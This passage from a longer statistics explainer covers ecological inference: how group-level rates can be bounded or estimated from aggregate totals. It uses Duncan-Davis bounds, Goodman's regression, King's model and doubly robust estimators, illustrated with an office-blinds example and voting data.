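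The lowest figure came from a computer search for boundaries that would make the correlation as negative as possible. A more ordinary set of compact zones gave 0.66. Huang shows that small, compact zones limit the error when the quantities vary smoothly across the map, and that boundaries drawn without reference to the data can produce only a limited range of results on average. But boundaries affect the result even when nobody chose them to influence it, as Robinson's different results for states and divisions show.

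### What totals prove by themselves

Robinson concluded that researchers cannot validly substitute correlations among areas for correlations among individuals. He pointed out that many different sets of individual figures fit the same totals. The totals still rule out many other sets, which can be informative. In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out how much the totals rule out. Manski treats their paper as an early case of partial identification, though the term became common only about 50 years later.

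The starting point is the *accounting identity*: a unit's average outcome equals the group averages weighted by the groups' shares of the unit. Let $x$ be one group's share of the people on a floor and $y$ the share of all blinds that are open. If $b$ is the share of that group with open blinds and $a$ is the share among everyone else, then

$$y=xb+(1-x)a.$$

This is true by definition, whatever people's reasons for opening their blinds. The observer knows $x$ and $y$ but not $b$ or $a$. Solving for $b$ gives

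$$b=\frac{y-(1-x)a}{x}.$$

The unknown $a$ has to lie between 0 and 1. The group's rate $b$ is lowest when everyone else has an open blind ($a=1$) and highest when nobody else does ($a=0$). Since $b$ must also lie between 0 and 1,

$$\max\left(0,\frac{y-(1-x)}{x}\right)\le b\le\min\left(1,\frac{y}{x}\right).$$

These are the Duncan-Davis bounds. In the original office, with 90 people in group A, 10 in group B and 70 open blinds, group A's lower bound is $(0.7-0.1)/0.9$, or 66.7 percent, and its upper bound is $0.7/0.9$, or 77.8 percent. Group B's bounds are 0 and 100 percent.

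Group A has between 60 and 70 of the open blinds, and group B has the rest, between 0 and 10. Both ranges span ten blinds, because one more open blind in group A means one fewer in group B. Ten blinds are only 11 percent of group A, but they are all of group B.

The bounds hold whatever preferences, habits or accidents determined which blinds were open. Narrowing them requires more information, because the count is consistent with every whole number of open blinds in group B from 0 to 10. The bounds apply only to behaviour, so inferring a preference requires a further assumption.

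### Why the bounds say so little about small groups

Group B's result is an instance of a general rule: the bounds exclude nothing about a group when its share is no larger than the share of open blinds and no larger than the share of closed ones. In symbols, the condition is

$$x\le y\quad\text{and}\quad x\le 1-y.$$

If $x\le y$, then $y/x$ is at least 1, so the upper bound is 100 percent. If $x\le 1-y$, then $y-(1-x)$ is zero or negative, so the lower bound is 0. Conversely, if the group is larger than the number of open blinds, its members cannot all have open ones, so the upper bound is below 100 percent. If it is larger than the number of closed blinds, they cannot all have closed ones, so the lower bound is above 0.

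At least one of the two shares, open or closed, is always 50 percent or less, so the totals always provide some information about a group that makes up more than half of the unit. They provide none about a group that makes up 10 percent unless fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the blinds are open. This is one of several ways in which evidence about minorities gets lost, but it can happen without bias or error.

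We can compare the bounds with the true values using Robinson's census tables. The ranges below come from applying the Duncan-Davis formulas to his printed totals, which he rounded to the nearest thousand people.

| Area | Black illiteracy: actual | Black illiteracy: bounds | White illiteracy: actual | White illiteracy: bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 5.3% | 0 to 100% | 3.6% | 2.5 to 3.7% |
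| Middle Atlantic | 3.7% | 0 to 86.5% | 3.5% | 0 to 3.6% |
| East North Central | 4.7% | 0 to 55.5% | 2.0% | 0 to 2.2% |
| Pacific | 2.6% | 0 to 94.8% | 1.1% | 0 to 1.1% |
| United States | 16.3% | 0 to 42.2% | 2.7% | 0 to 4.5% |

The bounds necessarily contain the true figure. They are narrow enough to be useful for white people but nearly useless for Black people, especially in New England, which had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents of all races. Those totals are consistent with every Black resident being illiterate and with none being illiterate.

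People challenging the result of Washington State's 2004 election for governor identified voters who had cast illegal ballots, but because the ballot was secret, nobody knew whom they had voted for. The challengers argued that the illegal votes would have split in the same way as the other votes in each precinct. The judge rejected this as an ecological fallacy. An expert witness had compared it to working out Ichiro Suzuki's batting average from his team's. In a precinct with 500 votes, five of them illegal, any number of those five could have gone to a candidate, from none to all, as long as the candidate received at least five votes and at least five votes went elsewhere.

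Smaller units can help if they separate the groups. Suppose all ten members of group B share a bay of 12 desks with two members of group A, and three of the bay's blinds are open. At most two of the open blinds belong to group A, so between one and three belong to group B, a rate of 10 to 30 percent. If the bay contained only group B, its total would give the group's rate exactly. Minorities spread thinly across every unit are the hardest to learn about from totals.

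### Assuming a direction

Researchers have to make assumptions to get a narrower range. In most work on ecological inference, they make assumptions strong enough to produce a single estimate. Elzayn and colleagues list a few exceptions, including Cross and Manski (2002), and propose making assumptions only about the direction of an association, an approach they call *monotone ecological inference*.

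In the office, the observer might have good reason to think that group A's members are at least as likely as group B's to have open blinds. The floor's 70 percent is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so group A's rate must be at least 70 percent and group B's at most 70 percent. Group A's range narrows from 66.7–77.8 percent to 70–77.8 percent, and group B's from 0–100 percent to 0–70 percent. However, the observer had to assume which group opens its blinds more, and the count only limits how big the difference could be.

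With many units, the covariance split shows what an assumption about direction contributes. The gap between two groups' average outcomes equals the total covariance divided by the variance of group membership:

$$D=\frac{\text{between-unit part}+\text{within-unit part}}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

Aggregate data provide everything in this formula except the within-unit part. If the observer knows that part is negative, the gap must be at least as negative as the between-unit part alone implies.

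Elzayn and colleagues' study of Covid-19 vaccination used totals from 3,115 US counties. They counted people who had received at least one dose by the end of 2021, and measured party support by the 2020 presidential vote. Without further assumptions, the vaccination rate among Republicans could have been anywhere from 77.4 percentage points below the rate among everyone else to 52.8 points above it. Differences between counties alone would put it 5.5 points below. If Republicans were also less likely to be vaccinated than other people in the same county, the true gap was at least 5.5 points.

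To set an upper limit on the gap between the parties, the researchers compared people of the same party in different counties. If a person's chance of being vaccinated depended on party but not on the county's political mix, the county totals would imply a gap of 47.9 points. But if people of both parties were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties, perhaps because of local policies or social norms, the gap was smaller, because part of the county pattern came from place.

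Together these two assumptions put the gap between 5.5 and 47.9 points, a range 67 percent narrower than the one without assumptions. The researchers needed only the earlier assumption that the two associations run in the same direction, which they call *contextual reinforcement*, and did not have to specify in advance that both were negative. Under this assumption, the pattern among counties shows which party had the higher rate.

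To check the assumption, researchers matched health records to voter registrations for about 1.3 million people. Republicans in the sample were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and people of both parties were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. The sample may not represent the whole country, but it is easier to establish the direction of an association from an imperfect sample than to measure its exact size. Someone with only group totals cannot make this check.

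They also estimated ranges for single counties, assuming that the directions held locally. In Contra Costa County, California, which leans Democratic, they estimated that 50 to 77 percent of Republicans and 77 to 87 percent of Democrats were vaccinated. In Galveston County, Texas, which leans Republican, the ranges were 36 to 57 percent for Republicans and 57 to 89 percent for Democrats.

The assumption of contextual reinforcement would have failed in North Carolina in 1968. Black voters were less likely than white voters in the same county to support Wallace, but white voters were more likely to support him where more Black people lived. These associations had opposite signs, so a researcher who assumed that they matched would have concluded from the county totals that Black voters favoured Wallace. The assumption fails in the same way in the two-floor office, where the shady floor has more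 open blinds in both groups and more members of group B. Whether the assumption is safe depends on why people in different places behave differently, which can't be learned from the totals.

Other assumptions restrict the shape of the relationship instead of its direction. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each racial group's average support for a candidate changes along a straight line as the Black share of a precinct rises. The totals do not determine the slopes of these lines, but the lines must stay within the average Duncan-Davis bounds for every racial mix.

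In the simplest example, a candidate gets 10 percent of the vote in every precinct, regardless of racial mix. In a precinct that is 90 percent Black, the bounds allow white support to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. But where almost everyone is white, white support must be close to 10 percent. Suppose average white support follows a straight line as the Black share of a precinct rises. To stay within the bounds everywhere, that line cannot rise or fall by more than 10 points in total, so white support in precincts that are 90 percent Black must average between 1 and 19 percent. Only the straight-line assumption makes it possible to use nearly all-white precincts to learn about white voters in precincts where they are a small minority.

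Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 459 datasets for which they knew the true answer. Among the datasets that met their selection rules, the method narrowed the Duncan-Davis bounds by about 45 percent on average, and the narrower range contained the true answer more than 97 percent of the time. The rules excluded datasets where the range from the straight-line model did not overlap with the Duncan-Davis bounds, a sign that the model is wrong. But the two ranges can overlap even when the model is wrong, so overlap does not prove that the narrower range is correct.

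## Estimating group preferences from totals, and the assumptions required

Researchers compare units with different mixes of people to get a single estimate for each group instead of a range. Suppose the original office, with 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, expands onto an upper floor with 60 from A and 40 from B.

| Floor | Group A | Group B | Open blinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90 | 10 | 70 |
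| Upper | 60 | 40 | 55 |

The upper floor has 30 more members of group B and 15 fewer open blinds. If each group behaves the same way on both floors, swapping 30 members of group A for 30 members of group B removes 15 open blinds, so group B's rate must be 50 percentage points lower. The accounting identities for the two floors are

$$0.70=0.9a+0.1b,\qquad 0.55=0.6a+0.4b,$$

and their only solution is 75 percent for group A ($a$) and 25 percent for group B ($b$).

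But perhaps everyone on a floor behaves alike, whatever their group. Then 70 percent of each group have open blinds downstairs and 55 percent upstairs. Group A has 63 + 33 = 96 open blinds among 150 people, or 64 percent, and group B has 7 + 22 = 29 among 50, or 58 percent. The groups differ overall only because most of group B sits upstairs.

Both answers fit the totals exactly. The Duncan-Davis bounds don't rule out either one, because across the two floors they range from 50 to 83 percent for group A and from 0 to 100 percent for group B.

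### Goodman's regression and the neighbourhood model

The answer of 75 and 25 percent comes from *Goodman's regression*, which the statistician Leo Goodman proposed in 1953. With more than two units, a single pair of fixed rates is unlikely to fit every total, so the researcher plots each unit's share of open blinds against its share of group B and fits a straight line. The line's height at 0 percent group B is the estimate for group A, and its height at 100 percent is the estimate for group B. The method estimates one rate per group across all the units, but no rates for individual units.

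Goodman advised against using the method where its assumptions fail. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, remarks that so many researchers ignored this advice that the usual practice should be called "Goodman's regression when Goodman's assumptions are not met". Expert witnesses in US voting rights cases have relied heavily on the method since the Supreme Court endorsed it in 1986. Plaintiffs in these cases have to show, without records of how individuals voted, that a minority votes as a bloc and that the majority usually outvotes it.

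The figures of 64 and 58 percent come from the *neighbourhood model*. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990) presented it in *Ecological regression and voting rights*, in connection with a lawsuit that accused Los Angeles County of splitting Hispanic voters between districts. They were consultants to the county's lawyers, so they had a motive to discredit the plaintiffs' regression, but readers can check their argument without trusting them.

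Freedman and colleagues objected to what they called the constancy assumption, that Hispanic voters behave the same way in every precinct apart from random variation. In Los Angeles, about 54 percent of Hispanic voters were registered Democrats in precincts with few Hispanic residents, compared with about 90 percent in heavily Hispanic precincts. Non-Hispanic voters showed a weaker trend in the same direction. Freedman and colleagues thought it more plausible that neighbors have similar incomes, housing and political opinions.

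In the 1982 primary for sheriff, the fitted line implied that 7.4 percent of registered voters would vote for the Hispanic candidate, Feliciano, in a precinct with no Hispanic voters, and 18.4 percent in an entirely Hispanic one. For a precinct with 50 Hispanic and 450 other registered voters, the line predicts 42.5 votes. Under Goodman's assumption, 9.2 of those votes come from Hispanic voters. Under the neighbourhood model, Hispanic voters cast only 4.25 of them, a tenth of the total, because they are a tenth of the precinct.

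The choice of model could change the outcome of the case. In one 1982 congressional primary, Goodman's regression estimated support for Torres at 88 percent among Hispanic voters and 27 percent among others, which suggests severe polarisation. The neighbourhood model gave 57 and 47 percent. For a State Assembly candidate, Goodman's regression estimated Hispanic support at 231 percent, which can happen because the method extends a straight line beyond the data without keeping it between 0 and 100 percent.

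The neighbourhood model has problems too. King objects that it assumes no racial polarisation within a precinct, contrary to decades of survey evidence. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that it generally can't hold for both precincts and counties. In the office, an observer who treats the two floors as one neighbourhood gets 62.5 percent for both groups, instead of 64 and 58.

There are many other possibilities. Suppose both groups are less likely to have open blinds upstairs, by the same amount. Each row below reproduces the totals exactly.

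| Drop from lower to upper floor | Lower floor: A, B | Upper floor: A, B | Both floors: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% |
| 15 points | 70%, 70% | 55%, 55% | 64%, 58% |
| 24 points | 67%, 97% | 43%, 73% | 57%, 78% |

In the last row, group B is 30 points *more* likely than group A to have open blinds on each floor. The difference of 15 blinds could come from the people, the floors or both. Data from more floors would not show which explanation is right if both groups' rates kept changing in step with group B's share, because all three would predict the same straight line. In *Models, assumptions and model checking in ecological regressions*, Gelman, Park and colleagues (2001) accept that aggregate data cannot test the assumptions of ecological regression, but add that these assumptions are more doubtful in some applications than in others.

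### What Goodman's regression needs

Goodman's regression does not require a group's rate to be identical everywhere. Let $B_g$ be the list of group rates in unit $g$, which the observer can't see. Let $x_g$ be the groups' shares of the unit and $N_g$ its size. With enough units of varied composition, the regression gives the right answer if

$$\mathbb{E}[B_g\mid x_g,N_g]=\mathbb{E}[B_g].$$

Kuriwaki and McCartan call this *coarsening completely at random*, where "coarsening" is the loss of detail when individual records become totals. Group A's rate may be 60 percent on one floor and 90 percent on another, as long as a floor's mix and size don't help predict the rate.

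The size of units matters when large units can differ from small ones. King describes New York election data in which Manhattan is a single unit, while the rest of the city is divided into precincts of about 700 people. Manhattan often votes differently, so an analysis that counts it as one precinct among many would get the citywide average wrong. Weighting units by population corrects this error, but not the error that arises when a group's rates depend on the unit's mix of groups.

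For voting, the assumption is usually hard to believe. McCartan and Kuriwaki's *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* notes that it would imply white voters have the same preferences in Seattle as in a heavily Republican rural area.

### King's model

King wanted estimates for each unit that always stay within the bounds. His method starts from the accounting identity, which confines a unit's two unknown rates to a line, so the higher one group's rate is, the lower the other's must be.

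King then assumes that the pairs of rates in all the units come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or above 1. This is a truncated bivariate normal distribution:

$$(a_g,b_g)\sim\mathcal{N}_{[0,1]^2}(\mu,\Sigma).$$

Five numbers describe it: a centre and a spread for each group's rate, and the correlation between the two rates. The method estimates all five from the units together, using both the fitted line and the scatter of the totals around it. It then finds the most probable points on each unit's own line. This gives an estimate of both groups' rates in every unit, with a measure of uncertainty. A weighted average of the unit estimates gives each group's overall rate.

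Suppose the average rates across many floors are 75 percent for group A and 25 percent for group B. A floor with 80 people from group A and 20 from group B should then have 65 open blinds, but the observer counts 70. The method has to divide the extra five blinds between the groups. If both groups' rates vary equally and independently from floor to floor, the estimates for this floor are about 81 percent for group A and 26 percent for group B. If the standard deviation of group B's rate is three times group A's, they are 79 and 34 percent. (I have ignored the truncation, which would make little difference to the idea.) Both pairs give 70 open blinds, so the choice between them depends entirely on the estimated distribution.

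This extra detail does not remove the need for Goodman's assumption. In King's basic model, the distribution of the rates is the same whatever the unit's composition. We can therefore write each unit's rates as an overall average plus a deviation, $B_g=\beta+\varepsilon_g$, where the deviation averages zero for every mix of people. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[B_g\mid x_g]=\beta\quad\text{and so}\quad\mathbb{E}[y_g\mid x_g]=x_g^{\top}\beta.$$

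The equation on the left is the assumption of coarsening completely at random, apart from the condition on size. The right one is the equation for Goodman's straight line. King's model describes the scatter around that line in more detail, but makes the same assumption about why the line slopes.

King states the assumption openly and argues that the bounds often keep the estimates accurate even when it is false. But *Iff the Assumption Fits*, a critique of the method, points out that the bounds are rarely narrow enough in practice to support interesting conclusions on their own, so those conclusions also depend on the assumed distribution.

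King also built a case in which the method fails. He generated 75 pairs of true rates and used them in two datasets with different pairings of rates and group shares. The rates were unrelated to the shares in the first dataset, while in the second, units with larger shares of one group had higher rates. In the second dataset, most of the true rates fell outside the region the model estimated. King concluded that no method could tell the two situations apart without an outside reason to expect a difference.

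In a simulation by Kuriwaki and McCartan, adding a single precinct made both Goodman's and King's estimates badly wrong. In the original 20 artificial precincts, one group's true support for a candidate was 50.8 percent, and both methods came within half a point. In the added precinct, that group made up 90 percent of voters and supported the candidate unanimously. True support rose only to 53 percent, but Goodman's estimate was more than 40 points too high, and King's was not much better.

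Imai, Lu and Strauss (2008), in *Bayesian and Likelihood Inference for 2 x 2 Ecological Tables*, treat the unseen rates as missing data. They distinguish three problems: choosing the wrong distribution, rates that are related to observed features of the unit, and information lost in aggregation. A more flexible distribution helps only with the first.

### More than two groups or outcomes

Voters may belong to four ethnic groups and choose among three parties, or abstain. King's model becomes awkward here because truncated normal distributions are difficult to compute in many dimensions. Rosen, Jiang and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference for Ecological Inference*, model the counts of each outcome instead. Each group in a unit has its own probability of each outcome, $\beta_g$, and the unit's totals follow a multinomial distribution:

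$$\text{counts}_g\sim\text{Multinomial}(N_g,\;\beta_g^{\top}x_g).$$

The result is a full table of groups by outcomes, for each unit and overall. Each group's probabilities come from a separate Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for shares that add up to 100 percent. Rosen and colleagues also offer a faster version that uses only averages.

The multinomial distribution treats everyone in a unit as drawing from the same set of probabilities. Suppose a floor has 50 members of group A, who always open their blinds, and 50 of group B, who never do. Exactly 50 blinds will be open every day. The model replaces these people with 100 coin tosses, whose total would typically be several above or below 50. Kuriwaki and McCartan also criticise the separate Dirichlet distributions because they don't allow for correlation between how two groups behave in the same place.

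Greiner and Quinn's 2009 model addresses both problems. It models each group's counts with a separate multinomial distribution and uses a multivariate normal distribution to let the groups' probabilities vary together. The normal distribution applies on a logit scale, which converts probabilities into numbers that can take any value. Their software is no longer in the main public archive for the statistical language R, so the model of Rosen and colleagues remains more widely used.

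In both models, the expected totals are still the group rates weighted by the group shares, so the researcher still has to assume that the rates don't depend on composition. Kuriwaki and McCartan count more than twenty teams that have proposed methods or adjustments since King's book, and *A new method of Ecological Inference based on the Cressie--Read power divergence* (2026) adds another method. A new estimator can make better use of the totals, but researchers still need further information or assumptions to distinguish differences between people from differences between places.

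### Comparing like with like

Further information usually comes from a *covariate*, a measured feature of each unit, such as its average income or how much sun it gets. Suppose another building has four floors with 100 people on each.

| Floor | Light | Group B's share | Open blinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | 10% | 38 |
| 2 | Sunny | 20% | 36 |
| 3 | Shady | 30% | 74 |
| 4 | Shady | 50% | 70 |

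Goodman's regression on all four floors gives 29 percent for group A and an impossible 123 percent for group B, because it confounds the effect of shade with the effect of belonging to group B. Of the two sunny floors, the one with ten more members of group B has two fewer open blinds, which implies rates of 40 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B. The same comparison on the shady floors gives 80 and 60 percent. Weighting these rates by the share of each group's members on sunny and shady floors gives 57 percent for group A and 49 percent for group B.

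This calculation relies on *coarsening at random*. If $Z_g$ stands for the unit's covariates, the assumption is

$$\mathbb{E}[B_g\mid Z_g,x_g,N_g]=\mathbb{E}[B_g\mid Z_g].$$

Among floors with the same light, a group's average rate must be unrelated to the floor's size and mix of groups. The rates may differ by any amount between sunny and shady floors.

The assumption also determines the form of the regression. For two groups, the expected share of open blinds is

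$$\mathbb{E}[y_g\mid Z_g,x_g]=f_A(Z_g)\,x_{gA}+f_B(Z_g)\,x_{gB},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the groups' average rates for given covariates. For any fixed $Z_g$, this is a straight line in the group shares, but the rates can depend on the covariates in any way. The researcher should therefore let each covariate affect each group differently. To estimate group B's rate, she predicts the outcome for an imaginary version of every unit that contains only group B, keeping its covariates as they are, and averages the predictions according to how many members of group B each unit has.

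The answer describes average behaviour in the places where people are. In the four-floor building, the groups' overall rates differ by about 7 points, but their rates on each floor differ by 20. Like the within-unit part of the covariance, the 20-point gap is probably the better guide to preferences.

It can be easier to judge an assumption about individuals than one about averages. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* gives an individual-level version. If $Y_i$ is person $i$'s outcome, $X_i$ her group and $G_i$ her unit, then

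$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i\mid G_i=g,X_i=k,Z_g=z]=\mathbb{E}[Y_i\mid X_i=k,Z_g=z].$$

The individual version of the assumption requires that, once we know an accountant's group and how sunny her floor is, learning which floor it is doesn't change our prediction about her blind. This implies coarsening at random but is stricter. If some floors have stiff blinds that nobody likes to touch, and the observer doesn't know which floors, the individual version fails because knowing the floor would improve the prediction. Coarsening at random can still hold if stiff blinds are no more common on floors with many accountants, or on large floors, than elsewhere.

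### Controls can use up the variation

If every sunny floor had 10 percent group B and every shady floor had 40 percent, there would be no comparison left to make after controlling for light. Researchers call the requirement that composition still varies *positivity*. Formally, if $f(x\mid z)$ is the density of group shares among units with covariates $z$, there must be some $\delta$ such that

$$f(x\mid z)>\delta>0\quad\text{for every possible mix }x.$$

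Any mix of the groups should be possible among sunny floors, including only one group. Real data rarely contain single-group floors, so researchers usually have to extend a fitted line well beyond the mixes they observed.

The original two floors show what this does to the estimate for a small group. Goodman's estimate for group B is three times the upper floor's rate minus twice the lower floor's:

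$$3\times55-2\times70=25.$$

One more open blind upstairs raises the estimate for group B by 3 points and lowers group A's by a third of a point. If the upper floor had 20 members of group B instead of 40, one blind would change group B's estimate by 9 points, and if it had 11, by 90 points.

Kuriwaki and McCartan note that estimates of how differently men and women vote are unstable for the same reason, since most areas have nearly equal numbers of each. The controls that make coarsening at random most believable also often leave the least variation to estimate from. In their example of the 1968 Wallace vote, it would help to compare counties where a similar share of the population was enslaved in 1860, because white voters in those counties may have had more similar politics. But that share predicts a county's Black population in 1968 so well that the counties being compared would differ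 little in their Black population.

### The doubly robust estimator

With many covariates, it is also hard to know what shape $f_A$ and $f_B$ should take. Support for a party might fall steeply just outside a city and then level off, for example. McCartan and Kuriwaki's estimator fits a flexible regression with many possible curves and interactions, and penalises large coefficients so that it doesn't chase noise. Because the penalty can itself bias the estimate, they add a correction:

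$$\hat\beta_k=\sum_g\Big[\underbrace{p_{gk}\,\hat f_k(Z_g)}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\hat\alpha_{gk}\,(y_g-\hat y_g)}_{\text{correction}}\Big].$$

Here $p_{gk}$ is the share of group $k$'s members who are in unit $g$. The prediction part is the average described above for imaginary units with only one group. The correction multiplies the difference between each unit's actual outcome $y_g$ and its fitted value $\hat y_g$ by a weight $\hat\alpha_{gk}$.

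In the two-floor office, the weights for group B are 3 and −2, as in the calculation above. In general, the weights turn the units' totals into an estimate for one group. The method estimates them separately from the regression. If the regression is right, its errors average out and the correction adds only noise. If the regression is wrong but the weights are right, the correction cancels the regression's bias. Statisticians call an estimator *doubly robust* when it needs only one of its two parts to be right.

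Both parts still rely on coarsening at random. Double robustness protects against choosing the wrong curve for a covariate, but not against leaving out a covariate that matters. The correction can also push an estimate below 0 or above 100 percent, even when the regression stays within those limits.

The method can also produce estimates for single units if we further assume that the spread of group rates and the correlation between them are also unrelated to composition and size once the covariates are known. Adding more units doesn't reduce the uncertainty about any one unit to zero, because each unit still has only one total.

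### How much an omitted variable could matter

Researchers can't measure everything, so *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* includes a way to calculate how much damage an omitted variable could do. If coarsening at random would hold with that variable included, the error from leaving it out satisfies

$$|\text{bias}|\le\rho\,S\,C_\gamma\,C_\alpha.$$

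$S$ is a scale that the researcher can estimate from the data, and $\rho$ is a correlation that can't exceed 1. $C_\gamma^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that the omitted variable explains. $C_\alpha$ measures how much the weights would change if the researcher could include that variable, which depends very roughly on how well it predicts the units' composition. An omitted variable causes bias only if it is related to both the outcome and the composition.

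McCartan and Kuriwaki applied this to air pollution in 31,853 US ZIP code areas. They estimated that among people with household incomes under $20,000, non-white residents were exposed to 2 micrograms per cubic metre more fine particulate matter than white residents. But in the worst case, an omitted variable that scored just over 3 percent on each of the two measures of explained variation could account for the entire gap.

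To judge whether such a variable is likely, they left out each known covariate in turn and measured its strength. A variable as influential as education, poverty, population density or urban location probably wouldn't reverse the result, but one as influential as geographic position easily could. This comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the missing variable could be stronger than any of the known ones.

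Coarsening at random can also be tested, up to a point. The assumption implies a straight line in the group shares for any given covariates, so a clear curve is evidence against it. McCartan and Kuriwaki provide a test for such curves, but they warn that it can miss violations and doesn't measure the bias from those it finds, so they recommend relying mainly on the sensitivity analysis. More fundamentally, the test would pass all three explanations for the two-floor office, because each produces a perfectly straight line, even though coarsening at random holds only for the first.

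*Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) is more optimistic, arguing that if groups' rates vary randomly between units, regression can test for both the neighbourhood model and aggregation bias, and that data on more than two groups permit stronger tests. But these tests require an assumption about how the rates vary, which someone who doubts coarsening at random may well doubt too.

### When there is only one unit

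An observer who has seen only the original floor can't use any of these comparisons. One total isn't enough to determine a line or the five numbers in King's distribution. The neighbourhood model still gives an answer, 70 percent for both groups, but only because it assumes that the groups are alike.

Dividing the floor into bays might help if the observer knows how many members of each group sit in each bay. Each bay would then be a unit, and the mix of groups might differ between bays. But the bays by the south windows get more sun, and if the accountants there chose their desks because they like the light, controlling for sunlight would not make those accountants comparable with the ones elsewhere. Dividing the floor doesn't help with the thermostat setting, because it is 22 degrees in every bay.

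## How well the estimates match known answers

Researchers can rarely check an ecological estimate, because they usually don't know how each group actually behaved. But a few public records contain the individual answers, so a researcher can add these up into totals, give the method only the totals, and compare its estimates with the true figures. Kuriwaki and McCartan did this with party registration by race and with ballots from the 2020 election. In both tests, the methods generally overstated the differences between groups.

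### Race and party registration in North Carolina

North Carolina publishes a list of registered voters that gives each person's race, party and precinct. The researchers used the list from July 2025, which covered about 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. Registering with a party is closely correlated with voting for it, though the two are not the same. The researchers applied each method to the precinct totals alone to estimate the share of each racial group that had registered as Democrats.

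| Registered as Democrats | Truth | Goodman | King | Rosen and colleagues | Doubly robust, with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White voters | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| Black voters | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Hispanic voters | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 12.3% | 28.7% |
| Gap between Black and white voters | 54 points | 67 points | 72 points | 66 points | 67 points |

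The first three methods used no covariates. The doubly robust estimator also used each precinct's education, income, age, population density and distance from a large city or research university.

Every method correctly showed that Black voters are much more likely than white voters to be Democrats, but overstated the gap. King's method was furthest off. Its estimate of the Democratic share was almost 6 points too low for white voters and 12 points too high for Black voters. The methods also understated the uncertainty in their estimates. For Black voters, none of the four 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true figure.

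The results for Hispanic voters were much worse. Goodman's regression estimated that 8 percent were Democrats and King's method estimated 86 percent, when the truth was 33 percent. The error in King's estimate was roughly 50 times its reported standard error of only about 1 point. Hispanic voters make up 5 percent of the list and no more than 27 percent of any precinct, so a method has to extrapolate far beyond the data to a hypothetical all-Hispanic precinct. The researchers also ran King's method separately for each group and each party, so a group's estimated party shares don't have to add up to 100 percent. For Hispanic voters, the estimates for Democrats, Republicans and everyone else add up to 114 percent.

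Covariates clearly helped with Hispanic voters, for whom the doubly robust estimate was within 5 points of the truth. They did little to improve estimates of the gap between Black and white voters. Kuriwaki and McCartan report that adding covariates reduced the error by 6 points, but they compared the doubly robust estimator with King's method, which differs in other ways too. Goodman's regression, which used no covariates, came within a point of the doubly robust estimate.

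The method of Rosen and colleagues had a different weakness. Its estimates depended heavily on how a small group of voters was classified. About 0.6 percent of the people on the list are registered Libertarians, who are counted with the unaffiliated voters in the table. When the researchers made Libertarians a fourth category, the estimate for Black Democrats fell from 83 to 42 percent, 31 points below the truth, and the estimate for white Democrats rose from 18 to 28 percent. This shrank the gap between the two groups from 66 points to about 15.

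### Why concentrated precincts mislead

Kuriwaki and McCartan attribute much of the exaggerated gap to differences among Black voters. Those in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than those in mixed ones. This violates the assumption of coarsening at random and makes the estimates come out too far apart.

Suppose there are two precincts of 100 voters. In both, 20 percent of white voters are Democrats. The first has 10 Black voters, of whom 6 are Democrats, and the second has 50, of whom 40 are Democrats. The precincts therefore have 24 and 50 Democrats. Because the second precinct has 26 more Democrats and 40 more Black voters, Goodman's regression estimates that the groups differ by 65 points, with 82.5 percent of Black voters and 17.5 percent of white voters being Democrats. The true figures are 77 and 20 percent. The regression counts a difference between the two precincts'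 Black voters as a difference between Black and white voters, so its estimate is too high for Black voters and too low for white voters, as happened in North Carolina.

A few precincts can strongly influence the result. Only 17 of the 2,465 precincts are more than 90 percent Black, but they are the closest in the data to the all-Black precinct that the method is meant to describe.

White and Hispanic voters near the centre of a large city are also less often Republican than those further out. This relationship is curved, so a straight-line control for distance would miss part of it. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that controlling for distance helped so little because precincts at a similar distance from a city tend to have a similar racial mix, which leaves little variation in racial mix to learn from.

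In their vaccination study, Elzayn and colleagues treated this kind of estimate as an upper limit on the gap. The North Carolina regression would have been correct if read as showing that the true gap is at most 67 points, but it is a mistake to treat 67 as the size of the gap.

### Voters who split their tickets

The second test was to estimate how many people voted for one party's candidate for president and the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. Here the groups are the supporters of each presidential candidate. Precinct results give the totals for both contests but don't show how many people split their tickets. Kuriwaki and McCartan knew the answer because they had anonymous records of individual ballots from 2020. They tested the methods in 63 congressional districts, or the parts of them that had records.

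Ticket splitting was rare. Of the people who voted for Biden or Trump, 5.2 percent chose the other party's House candidate, and another 3.9 percent chose a third party or skipped the House race. Most of the estimates were too low. More than half of those from Rosen and colleagues' method were 2 to 3 points too low, a large error when the true figure is about 5 percent. Goodman's regression, restricted to possible values, was off by 3.4 points on average. King's method was somewhat more accurate than either, but it also usually underestimated.

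In the available part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16 percent of Biden voters supported the Republican incumbent, Mike Gallagher. The regression line implies that 9 percent did, and also that 102 percent of Trump voters supported him.

Where ticket splitters live explains both errors. Biden and Trump voters were both least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for their candidate. Suppose that 10 percent of Biden voters split their tickets in an evenly divided precinct, but only 2 percent do in a precinct of the same size where Biden won 90 percent. If every Trump voter votes Republican for the House, the Republican candidate gets 55 percent in the first precinct and 11.8 percent in the second. A line through those two points implies that 1 percent of Biden voters split their tickets, when the true figure is almost 5 percent, and that 109 percent of Trump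 voters voted Republican, when the true figure is 100 percent.

So loyal partisans in one-sided precincts affected the estimates in the same way as Black Democrats in heavily Black precincts. In both cases, people surrounded by their own group fit the group's stereotype more closely than its other members did, and the methods extrapolated from their behaviour to the whole group.

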